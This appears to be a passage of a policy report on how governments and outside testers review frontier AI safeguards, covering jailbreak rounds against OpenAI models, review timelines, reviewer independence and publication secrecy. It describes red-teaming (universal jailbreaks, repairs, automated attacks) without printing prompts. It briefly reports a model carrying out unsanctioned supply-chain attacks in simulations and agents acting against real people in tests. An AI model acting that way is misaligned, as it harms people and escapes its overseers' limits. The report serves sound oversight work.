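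OpenAI also doesn't say how long each round took, so the public knows that skilled testers kept finding jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 but not whether each repair made the next one harder to find. Increasing difficulty was the best evidence of progress in UK AISI's earlier work on GPT-5.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for releasing the model despite this. UK AISI had inside help that criminals lack, and a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, which gives monitoring a chance to catch the attacker and lead to a ban. OpenAI also thought the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so a broad release would help defenders more than attackers. These arguments support accepting the remaining risk, but they give no reason to expect the repaired safeguards to survive another round of testing. Because several rounds had each produced a universal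 jailbreak, the best forecast is that the next one would have too.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the highest in its risk framework. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. So a company will sometimes delay a release despite commercial pressure, at least when its own rules call for stronger protection.

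Much of the testing before launch was regression testing with old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them. None of these produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark of real browser flaws. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The company added mitigations and was still testing them against new and adapted attacks when it published the card.

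OpenAI also says that automated attackers generated the requests behind Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks, and that they were built to break earlier GPT models. This partly explains why GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59%. Half the requests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, and Astra's refusals of those requests are better evidence that the improvement extends to new jailbreaks.

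Four private organisations tried to jailbreak Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that the policy forbids and leave the model able to do the work. For GPT-5.6, the first test was whether a jailbreak produced forbidden answers to several requests. Astra's stricter criteria are closer to real harm, but they make a result of "none found" more likely, so the two results aren't comparable.

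The safeguards section of OpenAI's Astra card doesn't mention a government tester. The card mentions UK AISI elsewhere, for work on whether the model follows its developer's intentions and whether people can monitor its reasoning. The table compares this card with the two earlier ones.

| System card | CAISI's role | UK AISI's role | Last reported check of the cyber repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | Cyber and biological capability | Cyber capability and cyber safeguards | Private testers' jailbreaks blocked, UK AISI unable to verify |
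| GPT-5.6, July | No mention under biology, cyber or safeguards | Cyber capability, alignment, monitoring and cyber safeguards | OpenAI's own jailbreak down to 0%, no reported UK AISI retest of the last repairs |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | No mention under safeguards | Alignment and monitoring, no mention under safeguards | Old jailbreaks still blocked, new mitigations still in testing |

None of the three safeguards sections mentions a test by CAISI, although CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during its preview. For GPT-5.5, CAISI received a version close to the launch model and another with fewer refusals, and used both to measure the model's capabilities. UK AISI may have attacked Astra's safeguards even though Astra's safeguards section doesn't mention it. If it did not, Astra, the first model at OpenAI's highest cyber level, launched without a check by the team that had broken the safeguards of its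 two predecessors.

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and UK AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) two weeks later. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards to measure the models' abilities, so the report does not show how well the safeguards work.

### Testing early or late

Starting the review early gives the developer time to make large repairs, but the reviewers are then attacking a system that will change before release. If they wait for the final system, any serious finding could delay the launch. The review of Fable 5 had both problems, since participants in the public bug bounty attacked an older model and UK AISI had only about two days with the final safeguards.

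The best split between early and late testing depends on how long each kind of repair takes. A developer can sometimes correct a setting in a day and retrain a classifier in days or weeks, but may need longer to redesign the arrangement of safeguards. It therefore makes sense to look for weaknesses in the overall design early and leave particular wordings and thresholds until later. Activation classifiers have to be tested late in any case, because the developer can't finish tuning them until the model is nearly finished. Officials prefer to test near-final models, which helps with the final check but leaves less time to fix any problems it finds.

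Three periods from 2026 give an idea of how much time a review might have.

| Period | Length | Who could use the model | What had to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access under the executive order | Up to 30 days | Government reviewers, before other trusted partners | Whatever the two sides agree |
| Fable 5, from the order to its withdrawal | 18 days | No customers | Negotiation, a new classifier and CAISI's tests |
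| GPT-5.6, from preview to public launch | 13 days | About 20 companies | CAISI's tests, more red-teaming and repairs |

Repairing and retesting a safeguard takes longer than finding a jailbreak, which took UK AISI six hours for GPT-5.5 and often only hours for GPT-5.6. If one round of attack, repair and retest lasts ten days, a 30-day review has room for three rounds, while a review of 18 or 13 days has room for only one. The ten-day figure is an assumption. Actual repairs have taken from one business day for the flaw in ChatGPT Agent to as much as 18 days for Fable 5's new classifier.

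Earlier testing also made the two shorter periods less rushed. Private testers had been attacking GPT-5.6 for more than three weeks when the preview began, and several groups had tested Fable 5 or its safeguards before launch. Thirteen days would be very short for a model that no outsider had seen.

A limited preview eases some of the schedule pressure, because the developer already has customers while testing continues. It also provides evidence that a red team can't. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the preview as partly a test of whether legitimate users could still finish their normal work. A preview provides weak evidence about jailbreaks, since vetted companies have little reason to attack the product. OpenAI planned a shorter preview for Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were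 to follow within days.

### After the release

A review's verdict starts to go out of date as soon as the developer changes something. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) described updates to Sol and Luna on 7 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) described GPT-6.2 on 17 November. The gaps were 19, 15, 19 and 22 days, so a 30-day review of any version would still have been running when the next appeared. If the other four developers with CAISI agreements kept the same pace, CAISI would face a new version about every four days.

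CAISI can't fully review every release with a few dozen people, and most releases probably don't need a full review. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models. A reviewer could rerun the recorded jailbreaks, a process that a small team can largely automate, and keep full reviews for large changes.

Safeguards may need retesting even when the model stays the same. On 29 September OpenAI added a section to Astra's card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works unattended for long periods gives an attacker different opportunities than a chat window does, so earlier tests of Astra may not cover dots. Developers also retrain classifiers to reduce false positives, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier in August.

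Sometimes only the attackers' methods or the testers' knowledge change. On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, UK AISI published a new evaluation of the model. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That finding concerns the model's own conduct, not misuse by customers, but testers could also discover a new kind of jailbreak weeks after a launch.

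Developers do most of the monitoring because they can see live traffic. OpenAI runs automated attacks continuously after release and has a team on duty around the clock to respond to new jailbreaks. When it confirms one, it repairs the safeguards and adds the jailbreak to its regression tests. A government reviewer sees none of this unless the developer reports it. The developer and the reviewer should therefore agree before release on which events the developer must report and what action each will trigger.

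| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A much more capable model, or a redesign of the safeguards | Full review |
| A minor update to the model | Rerun of recorded jailbreaks and a two-day open search |
| A classifier that blocks fewer requests | The same harmful requests and jailbreaks on the old and new versions |
| A new product or powerful tool on the same model | Open search of that product |
| A new jailbreak rated High or above | Review of the jailbreak, its variations and the repair |
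| A new method of attack | Trial of the method on the current version |
| Six months without any of these | Short open search |

### A sample schedule for a 30-day review

Larkspur AI, the invented developer from the earlier examples, plans to release a stronger model called Larkspur 4. The company agrees to a 30-day review of the model's cyber safeguards, and both sides sign the scope statement before the review begins.

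| Days | Work | Decision at the end | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Both sides send the same 100 requests and compare the results and version numbers. | Do the testers have the right system? | The results differ, or access still doesn't work on day 3. |
| 3–9 | Testers run an open search and report serious jailbreaks within 24 hours. | Which jailbreaks must Larkspur repair before release? | Testers lack classifier scores or the content policy, or spend days on faults that Larkspur already knew about. |
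| 10–14 | Larkspur makes repairs. Testers prepare variations and keep them secret. | Is the new version ready to attack? | Larkspur has no date for a repair, or has blocked only the exact wording in the report. |
| 15–17 | Testers try the reported jailbreaks, the secret variations and harmless requests. | Does Larkspur need a second repair? | An old jailbreak works again, or false positives rise sharply. |
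| 18–21 | Larkspur makes its last changes and freezes the release configuration. | Is this exactly what customers will get? | Engineers are still changing the model or its classifiers on day 22. |
| 22–27 | Testers repeat the comparison from day 1, rerun every jailbreak and make a second open search. | Do the safeguards meet the threshold in the scope statement? | Testers find a universal jailbreak as quickly as they did in the first search. |
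| 28–30 | Reviewers write up the results, and Larkspur decides what to do. | Release, limited preview or delay? | Larkspur announces the launch before it has seen the results. |

The freeze on day 21 matters most. If Larkspur changes a classifier on day 25, the reviewers have to restart the last stage or state that they tested an earlier version. Nobody can be sure a late change is too small to matter without at least rerunning the recorded jailbreaks, though a developer under pressure will want to assume so and may be right. The rerun should take a day or less if the testers have automated it.

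The hardest case is a universal jailbreak found on day 26. Larkspur may be able to repair it by day 30, but the reviewers won't have time to search the repaired version for others. Larkspur could release the model with an unverified repair, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. It could start with a weeks-long preview for vetted customers and finish the retest during the preview, which loses some sales but keeps the repaired version away from most attackers until the retest is done. Or it could delay the launch, which is the best choice if the jailbreak unlocks a capability that no other available model has. Larkspur and the reviewers should choose among these options before day 1, because by day 26 Larkspur will have customers waiting and a strong reason to call the repair good enough.

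## Independence of the reviewer and disclosure of results

Testers may have to tell a company that its product isn't ready for sale, or tell a cabinet secretary that his order was unnecessary. Readers can trust the result more if nobody with a stake in it could influence it. To judge this, it is easier to check who grants access, pays for computing, employs the testers, can overrule them and publishes the result than to ask whether the reviewer is "independent", which rarely settles the question.

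CAISI depends on developers for access and may come to depend on them for computing. The administration employs CAISI's staff and can overrule them, and since June 2026 it has kept CAISI's findings on American models from the public.

### What CAISI needs from developers

A developer that resents a harsh review can make the next one harder without refusing it. It could provide the model a week later than before or withhold the live classifier scores, and outsiders would probably never know. Testers who want access to the next model therefore have a reason to soften their findings. No public evidence suggests that CAISI has softened a finding for that reason, and in 2025 it reported weaknesses serious enough for Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

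The threat of export controls has made it riskier for developers to withhold access. That threat comes from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, so CAISI gains leverage over developers only by relying more on an official who can overrule it.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic offered government testers access to its models, along with teams dedicated to government priorities and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can have them tested independently. By then it had spent ten weeks working with the government as officials developed the executive order's approach, so it helped shape the process that will review its models.

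Company engineers who work beside the testers can explain an odd result in minutes. But they also see which attacks the testers are planning, and they may persuade a tester that an apparent failure is a harmless borderline case. After Amazon's report, Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether an apparent failure was such a case. Testers can reduce these risks by keeping some attacks secret until the retest and by grading answers without company staff in the room.

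Free computing from a developer is hard for a small agency to turn down. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that search would have cost CAISI about $1 million, a tenth of its yearly budget. But if the developer pays, it decides how long the search can run, and it may be able to see the attacks in its own logs before the testers report them. The two sides can agree in writing on the amount of computing before testing starts, so that the developer can't reduce it if early results look bad for the developer. CAISI could also run its graders and secret attacks on government machines.

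### Who employs the testers and who can overrule them

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. The Associated Press, in ABC News, says Burns was hired and fired within days. The department has not explained the change in detail. It might have worried about a conflict of interest or disliked Burns's link to Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell which.

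Fall resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of CAISI while continuing to run NIST, according to Axios. CAISI still had no permanent head in November. Whether permanent or acting, a director whom the department can replace within days is in a weak position to defend a finding the secretary dislikes.

Control then moved towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials would leave the centre for the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to co-manage the centre. In November,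 two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

This arrangement has some merit, because a finding is less likely to get lost between departments if the people who decide on a release hear from the testers directly. Supporters told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could do this work.

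Cairncross's roles support the critics' concern. He took part in the June talks with Anthropic at the Commerce Department and was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. His office was also one of two that asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. In a similar case now, a tester who found the safeguards strong would be telling a manager that the manager's own office had probably made an unnecessary request.

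Lutnick has much the same conflict, because CAISI and the export control bureau are both in his department. Only Anthropic has reported that CAISI considered Fable 5's earlier safeguards extraordinarily strong. If it did, that would be good evidence of CAISI's independence, because the view was in tension with an order Lutnick had signed. CAISI's favourable view of the new safeguards is weaker evidence, because by 30 June Lutnick wanted to lift the controls.

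### The administration's disputes with Anthropic

When the government restricted Fable 5, it was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of the company's technology. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts that earlier in 2026 the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, from November, reports that in August a federal court in California found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but that in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law.

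A court has found that part of the government punished Anthropic for what it said. That finding makes an unexplained order against the same company harder to trust, although it concerned a different decision and doesn't show that anyone interfered with CAISI's tests. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued more broadly in June that weakened agencies, contradictory aims and susceptibility to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks.

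The government also had reasons to want Anthropic's models back. The NSA used them, and the Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that the agency was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. So officials had motives to be too lenient with Anthropic as well as too harsh.

Officials asked OpenAI to hold back a model even though it had no public quarrel with the Pentagon comparable to Anthropic's. This is evidence that hostility to Anthropic does not explain everything. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* presents the request to OpenAI and the action against Anthropic as parts of one shift towards intervention.

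### The instruction to stop publishing

According to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal article, unnamed sources said that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order. CAISI could continue testing models and working with other agencies. Amrith Ramkumar was first to report this, in the Journal on 9 June, the day Fable 5 went on sale, under the headline *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

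The only stated reason was therefore temporary. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The instruction may partly reflect a contest between agencies over who would lead.

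Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. He argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's staff had become a trusted resource for developers, and he asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He did not object to the NSA's role, and said that the two agencies could help companies more by working together.

Officials finished the framework by 1 August, so the need to implement the order is a much weaker reason for a pause than it was in June. The White House doesn't appear to have announced an end to the pause. The centre has published some work since the instruction, so the Associated Press's November report that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST's list of the centre's publications, as it stood in early December, includes guidance on AI incidents and on measuring uplift. It also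 includes assessments of three Chinese models that came out after the instruction, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It shows no new assessment of an American model.

In practice, the halt still applies to American models. It may have prevented future reports more than it ended a regular series, since the earlier model evaluations listed under the CAISI name also concern Chinese systems. The centre's last listed test of an American model seems to be one it ran jointly with its British counterpart, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute.

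The public record is lopsided. A hospital choosing between an American and a Chinese model can read what CAISI found wrong with the Chinese one, but not what, if anything, it found wrong with the American one. The hospital might reasonably conclude that the American model's safeguards have fewer faults, which may well be true, but the missing reports are not evidence for it.

### The unpublished framework

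The administration has also kept private the voluntary framework that sets out how reviews should work. The executive order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold for a covered model. It does not classify the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* pointed out in August. A White House official replied, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The reply does not explain why the text should be kept private.

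Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the White House's decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and said that rules for such important technology should not be both secret and voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The Next Web objected that the secret benchmarks and thresholds, together with the 30-day preview, create a de facto gate that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge. Companies that officials have briefed know roughly what they are expected to do, but small developers who weren't briefed don't, and neither do customers whose suppliers may be waiting for a review.

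The framework was still private on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages, but they were almost entirely redacted apart from the names of a few officials involved, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* by the AI critic Marcus (2026). Deana El-Mallawany, the nonprofit's lead lawyer, argued that terms known only to powerful officials and companies invite corruption, as well as mistakes that outsiders could have caught.

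The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents around the end of October.

Officials could make two better arguments for withholding the framework than the one they gave Axios, but neither requires withholding all of it. The framework reportedly covers how the government will store unreleased models, including details that could help a thief, and officials may want to change the terms as they learn from the first reviews. They could leave out the storage details and publish the rest with a date and a version number, as NIST does with its draft guidance. Knowing about a developer's right to reply to a finding, or to learn why officials want a delay, would not help an attacker.

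### One sentence on Fable 5 and 21 pages on GLM-5.2

CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a week after Fable 5 was restored. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what the centre can publish with officials' permission.

| | GLM-5.2 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who published the verdict | CAISI | Anthropic |
| Length | 21 pages | One sentence |
| Date of the work | Completed on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release | Not given |
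| Verdict on safeguards | Mixed | Extraordinarily strong |
| Weaknesses | Safeguards allow help with developing cyber exploits, and block fewer sensitive biology questions than US models do | None given |
| Comparison | Named US and Chinese models | None |
| Method | Described in appendices | Not given |
| Limits | Covers jailbreaks by prompting only, and users who run the model themselves can get round its safeguards | None given |

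Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards, so publishing a weakness in them helps an attacker little. Fable 5 is available only through Anthropic, and a careless report might help someone break its safeguards. That justifies publishing less detail about Fable 5, but not leaving out how many attacks CAISI tried or how many days it spent. CAISI has already published some comparative information about American safeguards in its summary of the GLM-5.2 work, which uses US models as the reference for biology questions.

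Without the number of requests tested, a reader can't tell how much evidence supports a favourable verdict. Someone could describe the result as "extraordinarily strong" whether the classifier blocked all 20 harmful requests in a test or all 299. With 95% confidence, the testers could conclude that it blocks at least 86% of such requests in the first case and at least 99% in the second.

A company that controls publication can also choose which verdicts people see. Suppose CAISI reviews the safeguards of five models and judges only two favourably. If only the developers of those two announce their results, the public sees two favourable reviews and cannot tell whether CAISI reviewed any other models.

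A company's account can still be useful. CAISI's 2025 findings on ChatGPT Agent also reached the public through the developer, as CyberScoop reported. OpenAI described the flaws and disclosed how often the attack worked, which were specific and embarrassing details. Anthropic's sentence about Fable 5 includes no such details.

### What secrecy protects

A working jailbreak, or a precise description of one that the developer hasn't yet blocked, is dangerous if attackers get it. Even after the developer fixes the flaw, an attacker may be able to adapt the idea or use it on another company's model. Testers should keep the prompts and the model's harmful answers confidential, probably permanently.

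Reviewers also need to protect what they know about threats. For example, they might rate a partial answer about a pathogen as serious because an intelligence agency knows that a particular group is stuck on that step. Publishing that reason would tell the group that someone is watching it and which answer to look for. Publishing a benchmark's exact questions would make the benchmark unreliable, because developers could train their models on them.

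Developers may also be more open with testers who won't publish. An engineer who expects every known fault to appear in a government report may tell the testers about far fewer of them. This is the best argument for letting a company see a report before publication and for leaving out its trade secrets. It is a poor reason to let the company block publication, because companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to do so.

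These concerns apply to a small part of what a review produces. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so much of its own work should not need classified material. The table uses invented figures to show how reviewers could divide their findings on Larkspur 4, the fictional model from the sample schedule.

| Subject | Public summary | Restricted annex |
|---|---|---|
| System | Larkspur 4, release configuration frozen on day 21 | Design documents and thresholds |
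| Effort | Six testers, 13 days of open search, with classifier scores and design documents | Names of testers and their accounts |
| Findings | One High and two Low jailbreaks, with the general class of each | Prompts and answers |
| Repair | 300 secret variations of the High jailbreak, all blocked | The variations |
| False positives | 6 of 200 harmless requests blocked | The requests, if the testers will reuse them |
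| Severity | Rated High partly on classified advice from another agency | The advice |
| Company help | Engineers on daily calls, computing worth $200,000 | Contract terms |
| Limits | Biology not tested, account bans switched off | None |
| Disagreement | Larkspur rates the worst jailbreak Medium | Larkspur's technical argument |

The public column would show a hospital how hard the testers had tried, and a criminal who read it would learn that three jailbreaks had existed and that the worst no longer works. If the developer needs more time for a repair, the reviewers can delay publishing that finding and release the rest. They should set a date for publishing it, because a developer with no deadline can keep a repair "in progress" indefinitely.

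### How others publish

UK AISI publishes under its own name. It released an evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week of getting access from Anthropic, warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, says the institute was the only body outside the United States with the access to judge the model's safety. It adds that other governments don't want to rely on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. Classified assessments may therefore do little to help American companies sell abroad.

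UK AISI also publishes material that makes it look bad, including its report on the July incident in which AI agents acted against real people during its own tests. Disclosing its own failures makes its reports of other people's failures easier to believe.

UK AISI discloses less about safeguards than about capabilities. Its Frontier AI Trends Report covers models released up to October 2025 and gives times to jailbreak without naming the models. Researchers can follow the trend, but a buyer can't tell whether a particular product took 10 minutes or seven hours to jailbreak. The institute's findings on the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 appeared in OpenAI's system cards, where OpenAI chose the wording. UK AISI has more control than CAISI over what it publishes, but developers decide whether to give it access, so it probably still has to keep them willing to come back.

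An outside reviewer can use secret material without publishing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this in its October 2026 *Review of the ‘Misalignment in high-stakes settings’ section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

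Readers never saw those examples, but they learned that the withheld evidence pointed to weaker monitoring than the published evidence did. No public reviewer has made a similar comparison for the Fable 5 tests. METR was judging whether the models might act against their developer's wishes, not whether customers might misuse them, and Anthropic had agreed to show it the material. Still, an outside reader with access to CAISI's full results could report in one page whether "extraordinarily strong" was a fair summary.

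An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer covered by the law can't avoid an audit by withdrawing its cooperation. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do for their financial accounts, the auditors will have a reason to keep their clients happy.

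Annual audits would also lag behind model releases. OpenAI released a new version of its models roughly every 19 days in the autumn of 2026, and at that rate about 19 versions would come out between audits. Auditors could check whether the company retests its safeguards after each change and keeps honest records, but this couldn't replace testing a particular model just before its release.

### Proposals for reform

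In October, the Federation of American Scientists published one of the more detailed plans, in a paper by Mingyan Liu. The Defense Department would name federally funded research centres as assessors to provide an outside check on the NSA director's decisions about covered models. Candidates such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute already work on security for the agencies involved and have secure buildings. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

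Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. Liu accepts that another layer of assessment takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have government contracts and technical staff.

This would probably catch technical mistakes and make the assessors independent of developers. It would do much less about government pressure. The Defense Department funds these centres and is in a legal fight with Anthropic, so the company might reasonably doubt their neutrality. The paper is also about measuring what a model can do, while assessing safeguards would require different skills and access to the developer's classifiers. Readers would still depend on officials to publish the results.

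Liu's other proposal is easier to carry out. NIST would consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model. Companies could then see why they had or hadn't qualified, which would make it harder for officials to reward friends. The criteria need not reveal anything about jailbreaks or secret benchmarks.

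Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted the Great American AI Act, which would require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the Center for AI Safety. Under the Atlantic Council's plan, the government could restrict a model only on a written finding from CAISI, so there would at least be a record of each restriction. The public would benefit from that record only if CAISI could release an unclassified version. Budd's request to publish "to the extent possible" is more modest, and it lets the same officials who stopped publication decide what is possible.

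The most useful change would be to agree on the terms of publication before testing begins. CAISI has already renegotiated its agreements with developers once, and it could add a promise to publish a short summary of every safeguard review within, say, 60 days of release. The developer could correct errors and ask for a delay while it makes repairs, but it couldn't veto the summary. Because both sides would accept these terms before seeing the results, neither could suppress a summary just because it was embarrassing.

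A contract between CAISI and a developer can't stop the White House from telling CAISI to withhold its findings. Only Congress could reliably prevent that, by requiring the summaries by law and protecting the director from dismissal over a finding. Until then, joint reviews with UK AISI offer partial protection. The two institutes published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, after the June instruction, so they can still work together publicly. If they reviewed an American model together, officials in Washington couldn't suppress the findings on their own, provided the developer had agreed to let UK AISI publish.

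### A checklist for claims of government testing

These questions apply to any announcement that a government body has tested a model's safeguards. The two most important are who published the result and how many attacks the testers tried.

| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who published the result? | The testing body, in a dated document | Only the company under review |
| Did the body test safeguards? | Testers attacked the protections | "Tested the model" could mean its capabilities |
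| Which version did it test? | The exact release configuration | A prototype, an older model or no version given |
| Which harms and attackers did the test cover? | Both named | "Misuse" in general |
| How much testing did it do? | Counts, hours and a false positive rate | Only adjectives |
| Did the testers adapt their attacks? | An open search and secret variations | A fixed list, or only the jailbreak already reported |
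| What went wrong? | Weaknesses, with their severity | Nothing but praise |
| Who checked the repairs? | The testers who found the faults | Only the developer, or nobody |
| What did the company supply? | Access, staff and computing listed, with terms set in advance | No mention of the company's help |
| Who could change or block the report? | Nobody, under terms agreed before testing | The developer, or an official who also decides on the release |
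| What was left out? | Stated limits, and a reason for anything secret | No limits, or "national security" with no further explanation |
| Who decided to release the model? | A named person or body, with reasons | "Government-approved", with no named decision-maker |
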